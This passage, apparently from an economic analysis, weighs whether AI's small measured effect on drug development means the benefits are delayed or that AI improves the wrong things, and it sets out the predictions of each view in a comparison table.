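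A lack of gains so far is only weak evidence that the gains are still to come, because you would also see no gains if AI didn't help. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large US companies that use more AI don't consistently earn more revenue per employee. It suggests that the gains may come later, but also that, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may be keener to adopt AI.

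The two explanations make different predictions:

| | If AI is improving the wrong things | If the benefits are delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Numbers rise early | Numbers rise as companies reorganise |
| Phase II success | Stays flat unless companies get better at predicting what works in patients | Rises first at companies that adopted AI early and reorganised |
| Effect of more years using AI | Little | Growing |
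| New drugs per dollar | Little change, or a fall if weak candidates fill up trials | A fall at first, then a lasting rise |

The evidence so far fits the first explanation somewhat better, since the gains are mostly in early work on familiar targets. But it is too soon to reject the second. Using the Paul model's durations, a company that reorganised at the start of 2024 would see the first drug candidates it chose afterwards finish Phase II in early 2029, and drugs against targets it chose afterwards finish in mid-2033. If reorganised companies still have no better Phase II results than otherwise similar ones by the mid-2030s, delay will no longer be a convincing explanation.
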